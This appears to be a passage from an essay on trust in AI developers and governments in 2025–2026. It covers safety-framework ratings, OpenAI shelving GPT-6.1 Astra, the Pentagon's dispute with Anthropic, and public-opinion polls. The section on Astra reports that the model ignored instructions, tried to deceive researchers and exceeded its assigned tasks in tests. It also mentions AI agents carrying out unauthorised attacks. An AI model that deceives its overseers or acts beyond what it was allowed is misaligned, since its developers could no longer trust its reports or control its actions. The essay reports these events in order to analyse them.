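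These percentages rate the promises themselves, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still score 18%. The researchers also found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do or check later whether it had done it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. Grading requires judgements that a yes-or-no scheme avoids, so small differences between grades mean little. Like the other two studies, the index came out before the events of 2026.

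### Late reports and looser rules

Some companies kept their promises late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, although the public could already use the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised one within three months, but took about six.

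Other companies changed what they had promised. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version it adopted in February 2026 turned several of the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic again cited the risk of falling behind careless rivals.

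Both explanations are reasonable, and openly revising a promise is better than secretly breaking it. But the competition they describe already existed when the companies made the original promises, so those promises were worth less than they seemed. The new versions also give the least careful competitor a lot of influence, because its behaviour determines when OpenAI's exception applies and whether Anthropic follows its own advice. A law that bound every developer would remove this excuse, which is one reason to take both companies' requests for such a law seriously.

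### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI gave stronger evidence of restraint in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

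OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar adds that in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. People have fewer chances to catch such behaviour when a model works alone.

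The decision is more convincing than a policy document because OpenAI gave up at least several weeks of sales of a better product while competing with Anthropic and Google. The loss was smaller than it might have been, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier the same month. The company also had a strong reason to look careful, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before.

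The decision does less well on the other two parts of the test. OpenAI has not published a pass mark that would let outsiders see how far the model fell short. GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations, had met the bar for release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. That month it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI may have fixed the problems in those seven weeks. It could show this by publishing both models' results on the same tests, or by letting the evaluators who were promised employee-level access in September publish them.

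### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented test of the US government's behaviour began in 2024, when defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

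In autumn 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

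The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. A commander could reasonably worry about both. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

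On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either name it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

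Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and banned military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

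The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In the California case, Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law on supply-chain risks. The department was still free to choose another supplier.

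Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned that argument, because Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

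The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under a 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The other two judges suggested that an unpredictable model and distrust of its supplier could be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

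On 25 September those two judges ruled for the Pentagon and Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority relied partly on instances in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

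That last finding leaves out much of what persuaded Lin. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for raising the company's risk level, and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance in his announcement. The contract term clearly mattered, but it doesn't explain why the department did so much more than hire another company. The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every frontier model is unpredictable and a government could use the same argument against any developer it distrusted.

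The label under the 2018 law remains in force. In March the Defense Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

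On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

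### What other companies could learn from it

Each side relied on a promise it couldn't fully check. The Pentagon had agreed to two limits on its use of Claude, but Anthropic could not see how the military used the model or technically enforce the limits. Anthropic had to convince officials that it would not build its own policies into a future model without telling them. Outside testing could help officials check for this, and the Pentagon already tested each new Claude model before using it. Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests were insufficient.

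The government's public statements also did not match its legal position. Hegseth's post banned contractors from all business with Anthropic. In court, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A contractor that believed the post might already have cancelled a contract unnecessarily. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label.

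In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade groups warned the D.C. Circuit that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade groups and Anthropic both had an interest in predicting serious consequences.

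There is little sign so far that leading developers have stopped cooperating with the government. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access, and the NSA reportedly began using it in April. These companies may trust the government, or they may have concluded that refusing is dangerous. If they fear refusing, they would still sign agreements but would probably be less candid with officials.

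The dispute may have done the most damage by discouraging candour. Anthropic told its customer that the model was not reliable enough for a particular job, and governments need developers to tell them such things. A company that kept such doubts to itself and signed would have avoided the label. The export controls on Fable 5 gave developers another reason to be careful.

### Agencies that have to keep the promises

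Governments also make promises through the agencies they fund. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and said that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". The new mandate emphasised voluntary agreements with industry, national security risks and the assessment of foreign models. The agency continued testing, but under a series of directors who each served only briefly.

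Two of the agencies behind the review of frontier models lost staff or leadership in 2025. CISA lost about a third of its staff, falling from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400. The administration said it was returning the agency to its core mission. In April, President Trump dismissed the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh, without a public explanation. The NSA director now decides which models count as covered frontier models, so a developer has to consider whether an inconvenient technical judgement could get the director dismissed.

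Britain has done better at funding UK AISI than at legislating. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, yet the institute still can't require a company to share a model. When it changed its name in 2025, it also narrowed its focus to serious security risks. But in 2026 it published a detailed account of its own failed cyber tests. Disclosing embarrassing failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered gave people more reason to believe its other reports.

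Even a promise written into law can slip, as the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems showed.

### What the public thinks

People's answers about trust differ depending on whether they are asked about AI, the companies that make it or the governments that regulate it, though pollsters often treat the three as one subject. The table gives shortened versions of the questions.

| Question | Pollster, sample and date | Answers |
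|---|---|---|
| Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | Pew, 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Do you trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions? | Gallup and SCSP, 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | 31% fully or somewhat trust it, 60% distrust it |
| How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | Gallup and Bentley University, 3,007 US adults, May 2025 | 31% some or a lot, up from 21% in 2023 |
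| How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Pew, 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | 59% have little or no confidence |
| How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | The same Pew survey | 62% have little or no confidence |
| Do you trust the US to regulate AI effectively? | Pew, 3,605 US adults, March 2025 | 44% do, 47% don't |

The last two questions sound almost the same, but the share of people giving a negative answer differs by 15 points. Pew offered different answer choices, and a new president had taken office in between, so the gap doesn't reliably show a trend. AI experts don't seem much more confident than the public. Of the 1,013 Pew surveyed in 2024, 55% had little or no confidence in companies and 53% had little or none in the government.

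People who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI often want it to do more. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58% of the public worried that the government would not go far enough, while 21% worried that it would go too far. In the Gallup and SCSP survey, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. 72% wanted independent experts involved in testing AI systems, a larger share than wanted the government or the companies involved.

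All these surveys came before the Hugging Face attack, the Pentagon dispute and the announcement of Mythos, so they can't show how those events affected opinion.

There is less evidence on whether testing or certification would make people trust AI more. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance measures, such as independent verification, were in place. However, agreeing with this in a survey is easy, and KPMG sells assurance services.

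For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland about AI in situations such as medical diagnosis and music recommendation. A certification label increased people's stated trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. It eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked. The situations were hypothetical, and the study couldn't show whether people would distinguish a demanding certificate from a lenient one. If they can't, a lenient certificate could increase trust just as much.

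### Should anyone try to overcome distrust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more. On that view, the public's doubts about AI companies may be a sensible response to vague promises, late reports and revised rules. Many good institutions are also designed around distrust. Bank supervisors, for example, examine the accounts of honest banks without implying that they have done anything wrong.

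This is a strong argument for designing audits, incident reporting and model reviews to work even when the participants distrust one another. A regulator with the right to enter a data centre can inspect it whether or not it trusts the owner. It would be a mistake to delay such powers until relations improve, or to judge them by changes in opinion polls.

But some useful cooperation can't be checked. Nobody can force a developer to report a near miss that left no trace, or to disclose that its model is unreliable in a way no test has yet revealed. An official can't verify in advance that a foreign government will answer a warning honestly. People disclose problems more readily when they expect to be treated fairly, and the Pentagon dispute made fair treatment harder to expect.

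Distrust is most useful when it is selective. If people are as suspicious of OpenAI for shelving a model as they would have been had it released the model, the company gains nothing by holding back the next one. Customers and governments can encourage restraint without taking a company at its word by asking for test results and giving more business or freedom to the developers that provide them.
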